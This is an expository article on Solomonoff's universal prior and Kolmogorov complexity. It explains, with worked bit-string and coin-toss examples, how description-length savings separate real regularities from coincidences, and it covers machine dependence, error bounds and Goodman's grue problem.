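# How the universal prior tells a meaningful predictive match from a coincidence, and how AIXI and AIXItl treat exact and approximate matches

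## Programs, the universal prior and the data they must reproduce

The universal prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations before any observation has come in. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher trained in physics, developed it around 1960 as the core of a general theory of prediction. He wanted to solve the old problem of when a rule's agreement with everything seen so far is a reason to believe its next prediction. Agreement alone cannot be enough, because infinitely many rules fit any finite record perfectly but disagree about what comes next. Solomonoff kept all the rules that fit, gave more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and predicted with the weighted total.

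The data in this theory are bit strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. Computers already store data such as weather records and share prices in this form. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that classification can also be treated as sequence prediction. If each object is followed by its label in a single sequence, finding the label of a new object means predicting the next symbol.

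Different rules can reproduce the twelve bits 010101010101 without error. One writes 01 over and over, another reads out a stored copy of the twelve bits, and a third writes 01 six times and then only 1s. For the thirteenth bit, the first rule gives 0, the second gives no prediction, and the third gives 1.

### Programs and their lengths

Comparing such rules requires a common language, and Solomonoff used programs for a single fixed computer. In 1936 Alan Turing had described an abstract machine with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape for its working notes. Some of these machines, called universal, can simulate any other from a coded description of it, which is called a program. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend using programs as the set of possible rules, arguing that scientific models consist of precise rules, which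 a Turing machine can follow. They give the machine a source of random bits to cover truly random physical processes, which are an awkward case for this argument.

The universal machine in this theory reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and it can never change or erase a bit it has written. The length of a program is the number of bits in it.

The input tape holds only 0s and 1s, with no blank or other symbol to mark where a program ends, so the machine has to determine the end from the program's own bits. Programs whose end can be determined this way are called self-delimiting. No such program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would stop reading at the end of the shorter one. For instance, if 0, 10 and 110 are programs, then 01 and 101 cannot be.

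Requiring programs to be self-delimiting keeps their total weight finite. There are $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$. If each has weight $2^{-n}$, the strings of any one length add up to 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite and the weights don't define a probability. Self-delimiting programs are sparser, and their weights never total more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). In the small example, they total 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff met the infinite total in his first report, of 1960, and worked around it with an arbitrary discount on longer strings. Machines like the one above later provided a cleaner solution.

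With lengths in place one can say how complex an object is. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number that consists of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the first, while the shortest program for the second has to contain more or less the whole number. The same definition covers objects other than strings, such as a rule for computing probabilities, once they have a standard code in bits.

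$K$ depends on the choice of universal machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so the two values of $K(x)$ differ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, and Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical interpreter. There is also no agreed best machine. For any string, however irregular, somebody could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit. Rathmanner and Hutter ask for a "natural" machine without such built-in biases towards particular strings, but admit that they have no rigorous definition of one. The example below uses only twelve bits, far too few to avoid this dependence on the machine, so its program lengths are invented.

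### The sum over programs

Now feed the universal machine coin flips in place of a program somebody wrote. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, which turns the definition into a sum:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The star stands for any further output, or none. The sum includes only minimal programs. A minimal program for $x$ consists of the bits the machine has read when it writes the last bit of $x$. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with different unused bits added to its end.

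An output "begins with" $x$ only if it agrees with $x$ in every position, starting from the first. A program that gets eleven of the twelve bits right contributes nothing, and neither does one that writes a stray bit before the whole string, because the machine cannot erase output. After the last bit of $x$, the program may write anything, even for ever, or stop writing. Unlike the programs that define $K$, it need not halt. The program that writes 01 for ever counts towards $M$ of the twelve bits but cannot determine their $K$, because it does not stop after the twelfth.

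Suppose the repeating rule takes 10 bits and the changing rule takes 16, and the machine reads each rule in full before writing anything. The stored copy takes 17 bits, five for an instruction to pass the input that follows straight to the output and twelve for the data itself. The weights are whole numbers in units of $2^{-17}$, or one part in 131,072.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Thirteenth bit |
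|---|---|---|---|
| Write 01 for ever | 10 | 128 | 0 |
| Write 01 six times, then 1s for ever | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy the input to the output | 5 + 12 | 1 | 0 or 1, half the weight each |

The three programs together give 131 parts in 131,072, just under one in a thousand. The string's $M$ is larger because infinitely many other programs also produce it.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by counting, which makes it clearer why short programs should weigh more. They treat all bit strings of a given length as equally likely programs. For length 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. Of these, 1,024 begin with the ten-bit rule, because the other ten bits are free. Another 16 begin with the 16-bit rule, and 8 begin with the stored copy. The total is 1,048 out of 1,048,576, the same fraction as before. A short program gets more weight because it can be extended to a given length in more ways,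 so nobody has to add a preference for simplicity by hand.

### From the prior to a prediction

The prediction rule is ordinary conditional probability. If $x$ is the past and $y$ a possible continuation,

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

that is, among the runs whose output begins with the past, the share whose output goes on with $y$. Solomonoff described it as a procedure in an abstract of 2008, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*: feed the machine random bits until the output matches $x$, then keep feeding until it writes one more bit, and compare how often that bit is 0 and how often 1.

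In the example, the programs that reproduce the past have a total weight of 131. The repeating rule and half the weight of the stored copy continue with a 0, and together they make up 128.5. The probability of a 0 is therefore 128.5/131, or 98.1 per cent, and the probability of a 1 is 1.9 per cent. The stored copy fits the past as well as the other programs do, but it adds the same weight to both predictions. If the next bit is a 0, the changing rule is permanently ruled out, the stored copy loses half its weight because it now has to store thirteen bits, and the repeating rule has 99.6 per cent of the remaining weight.

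Papers on this subject mostly score predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. With base 2, the loss is measured in bits. With the probabilities just worked out, the loss is about 0.03 bits if the thirteenth bit is 0 and about 5.7 if it is 1. The product of the predictions for each bit of a string $x$ is $M(x)$, because the other numerators and denominators cancel, so the losses add up to exactly $-\log_2 M(x)$. For the twelve-bit string, the total is at most 9.97 bits, compared with 12 for a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error starts from this sort of sum.

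### Missing probability, and hypotheses that deal in chances

The example should also include a program that writes 01 six times and stops. At 15 bits, it would weigh 4. Its output begins with the twelve bits, so it counts towards $M$ of the past, but it supports neither a 0 nor a 1 as the thirteenth bit. Including it raises the total weight to 135, which gives a 0 a probability of 95.2 per cent and a 1 a probability of 1.9 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent is the probability that the sequence ends after the twelfth bit.

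A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose weight in this way, so $M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x)$ and the empty string gets at most 1. The inequality is strict for $M$ at every $x$ because some programs print $x$ and then stop, while others keep computing without writing another bit (Hutter, 2005, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*).

Solomonoff disliked this and preferred to rescale the predictions to sum to 1, which gives 98.1 and 1.9 again in the example. He had a long technical argument about it with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. Around 1992 Solovay proved that any such rescaling must change the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff replied in 2008 that, under his own method, the expected size of this change shrinks fast as the data grow. The leak is also limited when a computable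 source with complexity $k$ generates the data. The probabilities of "no further output" over the whole sequence then have an expected sum of at most $k \ln 2$, as he states in the *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

All the programs so far were deterministic, meaning each writes one sequence. Many useful rules are probabilistic, such as "seven days in ten are dry". A probabilistic hypothesis is a computable rule that gives each possible next observation a probability, and so gives every string $x$ a probability $\nu(x)$. It makes a record more or less likely, rather than simply matching it or failing to.

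A mixture combines many hypotheses into one predictor by a weighted sum:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu > 0, \quad \sum_\nu w_\nu \le 1$$

Suppose one hypothesis is a fair coin and the other is a coin that shows 1 nine times in ten, each with a weight of one half. Two 1s in a row have probability 0.25 under the first and 0.81 under the second, so they have probability 0.53 under the mixture. After the two 1s, the biased coin's share of the weight rises from 50 to 76 per cent, because it gave them a higher probability than the fair coin did. The mixture then gives a third 1 a probability of 0.427/0.53, or about 81 per cent. The universal choice of weights is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, which again favours short descriptions. With these weights, the mixture over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below equals $M$ up to a constant factor.

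### Why nobody can compute M

$M(x)$ can't be computed to a guaranteed precision because no general method can tell whether a program that has written nothing for a million steps will ever write again. The sum's infinitely many terms would not by themselves prevent such a computation. We can run more and more programs for more and more steps, adding $2^{-\text{length}}$ each time another of them completes $x$. The running total approaches $M(x)$ from below, but we never know how much is still missing. Estimates of $K$ approach it from above. Each shorter program found lowers the estimate, but in general we can't be sure that the last one found is the shortest.

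Predictions are harder to approximate than $M$ itself, because each is a ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall as the search continues. If the search in the example finds the stored copy first, then the changing rule and finally the repeating rule, the estimated probability of a 1 in thirteenth place starts at 50 per cent, rises to 83 per cent and then falls to 1.9 per cent. Gács and Vitányi therefore treat the formula as an ideal to guide practical prediction.

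### Origins

The idea nearly came up at the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956. John McCarthy held that every mathematical problem asks for an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence was not a problem of that form. McCarthy then wondered whether, if a machine was seen to produce the start of the sequence and keep going, the rest of its output would be a reasonable extrapolation. Gács and Vitányi report that the idea went no further there.

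Solomonoff developed the idea further in a 1960 report and then in a two-part paper. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of prediction but few rigorous results. Solomonoff thought it likely, but not certain, that the first model was equivalent to the others. The work drew little notice until Andrei Kolmogorov, who had independently arrived at the same notion of complexity, began to cite it in 1968. In 1970, Alexander Zvonkin and Levin gave the theory a rigorous basis with the semimeasure $M$ in its present form. Solomonoff used their framework in 1978 to prove that the predictions of $M$ converge to the probabilities of any computable source of data. From 2000 on, Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action with AIXI, an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward under a universal prior.

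## How a match is told from a coincidence

All three programs in the twelve-bit example fit the data perfectly, but only the repeating rule, at 10 bits, is shorter than the data. The changing rule (16 bits) and the stored copy (17 bits) are longer, so sending the string itself would take fewer bits than sending either program.

The saving of a description is the number of bits by which it is shorter than the data written out literally. If $x$ has $n$ bits and its description has $L(x)$ bits,

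$$\text{saving}(x) = n - L(x)$$

The length $L(x)$ includes everything the machine needs to produce $x$: the rule, any numbers it uses, and a correction for every place where the rule is wrong. The repeating rule saves 2 bits, while the changing rule adds 4 and the stored copy adds 5.

A perfect match is evidence of a regularity only to the extent that the rule's description is shorter than the data. Every string has a rule that fits it, since a rule can simply store a copy of the string, so a fit alone cannot distinguish patterned data from coin flips. A short rule can be evidence of a pattern because few strings have short descriptions. Of the 4,096 strings of twelve bits, at most four can have self-delimiting descriptions of two bits or fewer. Twelve coin flips therefore have at most a 4 in 4,096 chance of producing a string whose description saves ten bits or more.

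### Why large savings are rare

The argument works for any source with known probabilities, fair coins being one case. Let $P$ be the source's distribution. The code best suited to $P$ gives $x$ a length of $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, ignoring rounding, which for fair coins is just $n$. The saving relative to $P$ is then $-\log_2 P(x) - L(x)$. Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, build a statistical test on a result known as the no-hypercompression inequality. Suppose the data come from $P$, and before seeing them somebody fixed a prefix-free code (one with self-delimiting codewords) with lengths $L(x)$. Then

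$$P\big[-\log_2 P(x) - L(x) \ge d\big] \le 2^{-d}$$

To prove it, let $A$ be the set of strings on which the code saves $d$ bits or more. For every $x$ in $A$, rearranging the condition gives

$$P(x) \le 2^{-d} \cdot 2^{-L(x)}$$

When we sum both sides over all the strings in $A$, the left side becomes the probability that the data fall in $A$, and the right side becomes $2^{-d}$ times the total weight of the codewords for $A$. That total is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the probability of $A$ is at most $2^{-d}$.

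The proof uses no other property of the code. If $P$ is the source, the probability of saving 10 bits is below one in a thousand, 20 bits below one in a million, and 30 bits below one in a billion.

Ordinary file compression can serve as the code. Ryabko and Monarev found in 2005 that programs such as zip could substantially shorten the output of standard random number generators, a clear sign that the bits were not fair coin flips. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, show that the number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value, a non-negative score that averages at most 1 if $P$ is the source. They also describe this as a bet in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against $P$ at odds that would be fair if $P$ were true. Saving $d$ bits corresponds to finishing with $2^d$ dollars. If $P$ is true, the gambler finishes with at most one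 dollar on average, so the chance of finishing with $2^d$ dollars or more is at most $2^{-d}$.

The bound gives the probability of a large saving if $P$ is the source. The probability that $P$ is the source, given the saving, also depends on how plausible $P$ was beforehand. Discrediting $P$ does not establish the rule behind the code either. Chugg and colleagues point out that zip implies a complicated probability distribution, but its use as a code gives no reason to conclude that this distribution generated the data. Bloem and de Rooij warn that a code may beat $P$ for reasons unrelated to the pattern of interest, such as handling some other part of the data better. To prevent this, they encode everything outside the pattern with $P$'s own code, so that only the pattern can account for the saving.

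### Rules named before and after the data

Suppose somebody writes down the rule "heads and tails alternate, starting with heads", then tosses a fair coin twenty times, and every toss matches. A code fixed before the tosses could give all its weight to this one sequence. It would then need no further bits to describe the tosses, a saving of 20 bits. The probability of the match is $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576, which is exactly the bound.

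If the person looks at the tosses first and then picks a rule that fits them from a list of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, rules, the description has to include the rule's number on the list. That takes 15 bits, which leaves a saving of 5 bits and a bound of 1/32. Counting gives the same bound, because 32,768 rules can cover at most 32,768 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences.

| Rules on the list | Bits to name one | Saving on 20 tosses | Bound on the probability |
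|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The match is perfect in every row. The list has to include every rule the person would have accepted, even those they never tried. New tosses can still support a rule picked after the original tosses, because its 15 bits are counted only once. If the rule also matches the next ten tosses, the saving rises to 15 bits and the bound falls to 1 in 32,768.

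Bloem and de Rooij apply this to searches for patterns in networks, such as cliques, which are groups whose members are all linked to each other. A description of a network can list the members of a clique and then leave out the links between them. Suppose a coin flip decides whether any two of 100 people are linked, so that each link takes one bit to describe. Naming a group of ten takes about 44 bits and stating its size takes up to 7 more, so leaving out its 45 links saves nothing. Naming a clique of fifteen takes 58 bits, but the description can leave out 105 links. This saves 40 bits after the size is included, and coin flips would produce a saving that large in fewer than one in a trillion networks. A researcher can search any number of cliques for the best one without further correction, because the description already includes the bits needed to name the one she chose.

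A numbered list gives every rule the same penalty, whereas $M$ penalizes each rule by the length of its program, so simple rules get smaller penalties. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) uses this to resolve an old puzzle. A thousand tails in a row would convince anybody that a coin was not fair, yet this sequence has the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, as any other sequence of a thousand fair tosses. It stands out because it has a short description. There are about $2^C$ events of complexity $C$ or less, so the paper multiplies the probability of such an event by $2^C$ before treating it as evidence. An event with complexity 100 and probability $2^{-1000}$ then has an effective probability of $2^{-900}$. It is weaker evidence than an event with complexity 1,000 and probability $2^{-2000}$, whose effective probability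 is $2^{-1000}$.

This correction also relaxes the requirement that someone name the event beforehand. Gurevich and Passmore, in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), require a specification that is independent of the outcome. Shen, in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009), argues that a simple enough event qualifies even if nobody had thought of it. The union of all simple events of small probability still has a small probability when the number of tosses is large compared with the complexity allowed, and anyone could have named that union before the first toss.

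### Watching the saving as data come in

The universal prior includes every program, so it can take the place of any particular code. Its description length for $x$ is $-\log_2 M(x)$, and its saving relative to $P$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{M(x)}{P(x)}$$

This is at least as large as the saving of any single program. The values of $M$ over all strings of a given length sum to at most 1, so the proof above still works with $M(x)$ in place of $2^{-L(x)}$.

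In practice the data arrive one bit at a time, and an observer may check the saving after every bit and stop when it looks impressive. With some codes this habit destroys the guarantee. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* gives the example of normalised maximum likelihood, a code from statistics whose lengths depend on how many observations there will be in total (*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026)). With $M$ the observer can look as often as she likes. Writing $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ bits, and letting $P$ be the true source,

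$$P\left[\frac{M(x_{1:n})}{P(x_{1:n})} \ge 2^d \text{ for some } n\right] \le 2^{-d}$$

This is a case of an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The proof resembles the earlier one. For every infinite sequence on which the ratio ever reaches $2^d$, take the shortest initial stretch at which it does so. No such stretch is the beginning of another, so the output of a run of the universal machine can begin with at most one of them, and their $M$ values total at most 1. Each has $P(x) \le 2^{-d} M(x)$, so their probabilities under $P$ total at most $2^{-d}$. For a fair coin tossed forever, the chance that the saving ever reaches 20 bits is below one in a million.

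Nobody can compute $M$, but any program that reproduces $x$ gives a lower bound on $M(x)$, so a search can underestimate $M(x)$ but not overestimate it. If the program is shorter than $x$, the compression is real. Failing to find a shorter program doesn't show that none exists. Grünwald notes in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that one can never rule out a different model under which apparently noisy data compress very well.

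The same ratio also shows which infinite sequences contain nothing beyond coincidence. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one with no simply definable property of probability zero. Having a 1 in every even place is such a property under fair coin flips, so a sequence with it is not random with respect to fair coins. Gács explains in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) that the property must be simply definable because every sequence has the property of being exactly that sequence, which also has probability zero under fair coins. A property of probability zero counts as simply definable if a program, given any positive probability, can list initial strings whose total probability is no greater than that, such that every sequence with the property begins with one of them.

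Leonid Levin later proved that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense, with respect to a computable $P$, exactly when some constant $c$ satisfies

$$M(x_{1:n}) \le c \cdot P(x_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } n$$

The saving can then never exceed $\log_2 c$ bits. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) call the upper limit of the saving over the whole sequence the sequence's randomness deficiency. In *Predictability and Randomness*, Schubert (1977) reached the same result without knowing of Levin's, by asking whether any effective prediction method could gain on a sequence without limit.

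A random sequence may therefore contain striking coincidences. Opening with twenty heads, for example, would raise its deficiency by only a finite amount. In the endless sequence 010101..., by contrast, the saving relative to fair coins after $n$ bits is at least $n$ minus the length of the repeating rule, so it grows forever. A finite record shows only how large the saving is so far, so we can't use it to distinguish the two cases with certainty.

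### Addresses and decoders

Some descriptions look short because they leave out some of the information needed to specify the data. For example, a very short program can print every finite string in order of length: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on. Any observed data will appear somewhere in its output, so the program seems to be a short description of all possible data. But the sum for $M$ includes only programs whose output starts with the data (Hutter 2005, *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*). The program that lists all strings therefore counts only for data that begin 0100011011, as its own output does.

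Using the list to describe some other string requires the string's address. If the empty string is entry 1, each string's address in binary is a 1 followed by the string itself. The twelve bits 010101010101 are entry 5,461, or 1010101010101 in binary. This address is one bit longer than the data, and the description still needs the listing program and an instruction to skip to the right entry. A short program could compute this address because it is regular, but the string is just as regular, so a short program could also produce it without the list.

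A passage "found" in the digits of pi raises the same problem. Nobody has proved that these digits behave like random ones, but all the digits computed so far look that way. If they do, a given six-digit number first appears about a million places in, on average, so its address is about as long as the number itself. Sometimes the address happens to be shorter. Six 9s in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place, so their address has only three digits. This saves three digits, or about ten bits, but even a compact program that computes pi is many times longer than that. By contrast, the first thousand digits of pi, starting from the 3, take about 3,322 bits to write out. A program of, say, 500 bits reproduces them without an address and saves more than 2,800 bits.

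If someone invents a decoding scheme after seeing the data, the bits needed to describe the decoder must be counted too. Any twenty tosses can be made all heads by turning over the right coins, but specifying which coins to turn takes 20 bits, one for each toss. Gács proves more generally that applying a computable function $f$ to the data can raise their randomness deficiency by at most $K(f)$, apart from terms that do not depend on the data or on $f$. He remarks that a sufficiently complex function can turn any string into any other. A hidden message that saves 60 bits is therefore no evidence of anything if the decoder also takes 60 bits and its author used the data to design it. The standard table for turning bits into letters adds nothing to the count if the tester chose it before the data came in.

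### The choice of machine

A decoder adds to a program's length unless it is built into the machine. Bauwens and colleagues describe how to build in any algorithm $A$. Every existing program gets a 1 in front, and a 0 in front means "apply $A$ to the output of the rest". Existing programs become one bit longer, but using $A$ now adds only one bit, however many it took before. The same method can give any finite string a short program. The objection is that the short program then reflects the choice of machine as much as a regularity in the data.

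The $2^{-d}$ inequality still holds despite this objection because it applies to every code fixed in advance, including one based on a very odd machine. Such a machine gives short descriptions to odd strings, but coin flips produce those strings no more often than any others. False alarms become more common only if somebody picks the machine after seeing the data, and then the description must include the bits needed to specify that choice, just as it must include the bits for a rule's number on a list.

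Predictions, however, can change with the choice of universal machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares two universal machines. On the "natural" one, the program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On the "gruesome" one, the second program is shorter, so the prediction after ten zeros is a one. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.) In the twelve-bit example, the data fit the repeating and changing rules equally well, but swapping the rules' lengths would raise the probability of a 1 in thirteenth place from 1.9 to 98.1 per cent.

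The usual reply is that an interpreter has a fixed length, however long the data grow. If the interpreter that runs programs for machine $V$ on machine $U$ is $c$ bits long, then $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$ for every $x$, and the savings on $U$ fall short of those on $V$ by at most $c$ bits. A regularity that saves a million bits on one machine will therefore save nearly as many on any other that can run the first machine's programs with an interpreter a few thousand bits long. Likewise, the total log loss from predicting with $U$ exceeds the total with $V$ by at most $c$ bits over the entire future. Neth calls this the convergence reply, but argues that computable approximations to the universal prior do not always converge.

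A limit on the total error doesn't determine when the errors happen. If $c$ is 1,000 bits and the predictor based on $V$ makes almost no errors, the predictor based on $U$ can still give the correct value a probability of only 1/4 on 500 bits, and all 500 could come at the start. Hutter says his own bounds limit the number of large errors but don't show where in the sequence they fall. A bad start may matter more than eventual convergence for an agent whose actions have lasting effects.

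Researchers disagree about how large the constant is for reasonable machines. Andrei Kolmogorov expected differences of hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* a meaningful number. Levin thought one version of his construction might keep the constant within several tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful, recalling that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. Because the saving appears in an exponent, a difference of even 30 bits changes the bound by a factor of about a billion. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function as a formal standard of statistical proof in court. Half seriously, they suggest taking probabilities from a large language model instead, but people would then have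 to agree on a model and its training data.

For statisticians comparing a few well-behaved families of models, Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to refined minimum description length, which prescribes a specific code for each family, however the family is parameterized. He adds that the method needs extending when there are infinitely many families, and nobody has found a comparable rule for choosing among universal machines. Matching twenty coin tosses can save at most 20 bits, less than even Levin's estimate of the constant. The coin example gave definite figures of 20 and 5 bits only because its lists of rules were fixed.

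## Why a short description of the past predicts similar observations

A rule that greatly shortens the description of past data could still fail on the next observation. To see when that is unlikely, we must compare the predictions of $M$ with those of the hypotheses it contains.

### From one inequality to a limit on error

Let $\nu$ be any probabilistic hypothesis. Coin flips fed to the universal machine may happen to spell out a program of $K(\nu)$ bits that draws its output at random according to $\nu$. This has probability $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and the output then begins with $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$. Other programs can only add to the total, so

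$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

This is the dominance inequality, which Hutter calls the central ingredient of the convergence proof. The inequality as written here and the figures below omit a constant factor that depends on the machine.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the weights into losses:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + K(\nu)$$

The total log loss of $M$ therefore exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $K(\nu)$ bits. Statisticians call this excess "regret". The bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source.

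Suppose $\nu$ gives each day a 70 per cent chance of being dry and takes 100 bits to describe. On a record of 1,000 days, 700 of them dry, $\nu$ loses 881 bits, so $M$ loses at most 981. On a million days with the same proportion dry, $\nu$ loses 881,291 bits and $M$ at most 881,391. The most that $M$ can lose per day beyond what $\nu$ loses has fallen from 0.1 bits to 0.0001 bits. This bound doesn't assume that the weather is random or that $\nu$ is true. If the dry days follow some further pattern, $M$ may do much better than $\nu$.

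A program of $k$ bits that writes the whole sequence without error has zero loss, so the total loss of $M$ over all steps is at most $k$ bits. For the repeating rule in the twelve-bit example, $k$ is 10. Suppose somebody always guesses the symbol to which $M$ gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, $M$ gave the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit to the loss, so there can be at most ten wrong guesses. If $a$ is the probability that $M$ gives the correct symbol at a step, then $1-a$ is never more than $-\ln a$, so the sum of $1-a$ over all steps is at most $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9.

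When the source is itself probabilistic, even somebody who knew it would be surprised now and then. The right comparison is between the probabilities that $M$ gives and the true ones. Let $\mu$ be the source. By dominance, the average of $\ln[\mu(x)/M(x)]$ over the strings that $\mu$ may produce is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Both probabilities are products over the steps, so the logarithm splits into one term per step. Averaged over the possible next symbols $a$, the term for a single step is

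$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a)}{M(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \big(\mu(a)-M(a)\big)^2$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the past. For example, if the source is a fair coin and $M$ gives heads 60 per cent, the left side is 0.0204 and the right side 0.02. Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's error bound, here in the form that Hutter proves for any finite set of symbols:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{<t})-\mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

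Here $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ may produce.

If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the sum is at most about 69. An error of more than 0.1 in the probability of some symbol adds more than 0.01 to it, so we should expect at most about 6,900 such errors in an endless sequence. Solomonoff's original bound for binary data counts only the error on the symbol 0 and is half as large, so the limit falls to about 3,500. These limits are on averages, and an unlucky sequence can have more errors. Hutter cites a sharper result for a related measure of error, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total for this measure exceeds 69 by 20 or more is below one in 22,000.

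Like the other limits on total error, this one does not restrict when errors occur, so a few may come after a million steps of good prediction.

Decisions based on probabilities with small errors are also good. If a guesser who knows $\mu$ would make 10,000 mistakes on average, and $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, then under Hutter's loss bound a guesser who relies on $M$ would make at most about 12,500 on average. If the informed guesser would average a million mistakes, the limit for $M$ is about 1,024,000, only 2.4 per cent more.

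### Rules that fit until they change

Every rule that fits the past has infinitely many rivals of the form "follow the rule until step $n$, then do something else". The changing rule in the twelve-bit example was one of them. Past data cannot refute a rival that departs from the rule only in the future, so $M$ has to keep all such rivals, and their effect on its predictions depends on their weights.

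Such a rival needs the original program, a description of $n$, and a fixed instruction for making the change. It is about $K(n)$ bits longer than the original, which gives it about $2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight. The shortest programs for the different values of $n$ are self-delimiting, so by Kraft's inequality

$$\sum_n 2^{-K(n)} \le 1$$

There are infinitely many hypotheses in which the pattern breaks at some step, but their total weight is finite. As the data continue past each possible break, they rule out the hypotheses that predicted it, and the total weight of those that remain shrinks towards zero.

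Hutter turns this sketch into a proof that covers all programs at once. He adds a short piece of code and the shortest description of $n$ to the front of each program that reproduces the first $n-1$ symbols. The new program runs the old one for $n-1$ symbols and then writes a different symbol. Every program in the sum for $M$ has a modified version like this, longer by the same number of bits, so the probability of a break at step $n$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$.

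For the opposite limit, consider the strings that obey the rule for $n-1$ steps and then break it. No such string is the beginning of another, so their $M$ values total at most 1. A program that contains the rule can approximate these values from below, and any list of weights with both properties stays below $2^{-K(n)}$, apart from a constant factor. After $n$ ones, the probability of a zero is therefore

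$$M(0 \mid 1^n) \approx 2^{-K(n)}$$

again up to a constant factor. The same holds for other computable sequences, with a factor that grows with the length of the rule.

This probability falls unevenly as $n$ grows. For most numbers, $K(n)$ is at least $\log_2 n$, so the probability of a break is below about $1/n$. But some large numbers have very short descriptions. The number 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, while most of its neighbours have no description much shorter than their digits. If describing $2^{20}$ takes 15 bits and describing a typical neighbour takes 25, a break at $2^{20}$ is 1,024 times as likely as a break at that neighbour, though its probability is still about one in 33,000.

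Hutter admits that these spikes look odd, but does not think them absurd. Engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo doubles at each stage. He adds that we seldom know exactly how many observations came before us, and averaging over the possible starting points smooths the spikes out. Since the total over all $n$ is finite, the spikes cannot be both large and frequent.

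### Grue emeralds

Goodman's "grue" fits this pattern if the switch from green to blue happens at a fixed emerald number $n$. The green emeralds examined before then are also all grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that emerald $n$ will be blue.

If we write 1 for green and 0 for blue, the green hypothesis is an endless row of ones, and the grue hypothesis is $n-1$ ones followed by zeros. The program for grue has to contain $n$. If that takes 25 extra bits, grue starts with about one 33-millionth of the weight of green. Both hypotheses predict the emeralds before number $n$ perfectly, so those emeralds don't change this ratio, and the preference for green comes entirely from the prior.

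Goodman answered appeals to simplicity by imagining a speaker brought up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means blue before number $n$ and green from then on. To her, "green" is the complicated word, since it means grue before number $n$ and bleen from then on.

The same reversal applies to $M$. Suppose she records each emerald as grue (1) or bleen (0). Her record so far is also a row of 1s. $M$ depends only on the recorded symbols, so it gives another 1 the same high probability, but in her notation that 1 stands for a blue emerald. Building grue into the universal machine would have a similar effect.

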